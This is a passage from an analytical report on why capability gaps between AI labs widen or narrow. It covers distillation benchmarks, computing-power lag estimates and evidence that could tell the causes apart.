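|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
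| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored nearly as high as R1 in mathematics but almost a third lower on science questions. Estimates of how much computing power distillation saves also vary by benchmark, from several-fold on GPQA to more than a hundredfold on MATH. Epoch AI's evidence for broad ability is weaker. Olmo 3 beat the best other open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only one of the techniques used to build it.

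Distillation needs only a modest amount of data. The examples from R1 came to about 4 billion tokens, or word fragments. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and alleges that MiniMax had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange were around 10,000 tokens, the total would be 100 billion tokens, or 25 times as much as the R1 examples.

Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces a tenfold shortage severalfold but does not close it. Distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks but worse in general. A trailing lab also still has to do its own reinforcement learning for its models to reason well across many kinds of tasks.

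Suppose the leader's effective computing power, which counts better methods as well as more chips, grows tenfold a year. A follower with the same methods but a tenth of the chips is a year behind. If distillation makes up for a factor of three of that shortage, the lag falls to just over six months, which is within the range measured for open-weight and Chinese models. The lag stays there as long as the follower still has a tenth of the leader's chips. Epoch AI suspects that Chinese labs did not fall far behind because the gap in computing power stayed about the same.

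That gap may now grow, because American companies are building data centres much faster and export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy. A lab with more chips can also run more AI researchers, and Epoch AI expects these extra researchers to matter more. This could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in computing power stays fixed. In April, Epoch AI called the gains so far "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and thought that would probably change within a few years. METR's estimate for Anthropic, seven months later, suggests that it may have changed sooner.

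### Comparisons that could separate the causes

Several of these causes have the same effect on the gaps, so the useful evidence for telling them apart is when a gap changes, on which tasks it changes, and what else the labs had in common.

| Cause | Effect on the gaps | Sign that would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI speeds up the leader's research | They keep widening | The lab with better agents pulls away from a lab with similar research compute |
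| A new training method | They widen, then close as others copy it | Each lab speeds up once, soon after adopting the method |
| Unequal growth in chips | They widen in favour of the lab that adds more | Research compute grows faster before scores do, whichever lab has better agents |
| Revenue pays for more chips | They widen | Sales rise first, then computing power, then scores |
| Copying and staff moves | They narrow | A follower improves soon after a rival publishes a method or loses staff to it |
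| Distillation | They narrow, mostly for followers | The lag is short in mathematics and coding but long in factual knowledge |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the closest match in computing power. Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025 differ by only 10%, but OpenAI's researchers appear to have relied more on agents in 2026. OpenAI's lead over Google on the ECI grew from 2.0 points on 1 January to 7.1 on 1 July, which is consistent with agents speeding up its research, but fell to 4.6 by mid-August. The labs' computing power may also differ by much more than 10%, because Google DeepMind could have had anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100s, and the share each lab used for research in 2026 is unknown. OpenAI was also tripling its spending on computing power, which could have contributed to its lead. A fairer test would follow both labs over several releases and compare only the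 chips they use for research.

Labs could supply the missing figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a lab allocates its computing power and how much of its research is done by AI. Outsiders could use several years of these figures to check whether Anthropic's research compute began to grow faster before its scores did, as Tadepalli's argument requires.

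OpenAI and Anthropic have also already published a series of pretraining losses for their models, which measure how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. If a lab's loss kept improving at the old rate while its ECI scores rose faster, the speedup probably came from reinforcement learning. If both sped up, more computing power or faster research in general would be a more likely cause.

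Delayed releases, like Anthropic's with its Mythos-class models, can help show how much followers rely on distillation, because they can't train on a model's outputs until they have access to it. If followers regularly slow down during such delays and improve sharply a few months after the release, they depend heavily on the leaders' outputs. If their progress stays steady, most of it must come from their own research or from ideas that reach them in other ways.
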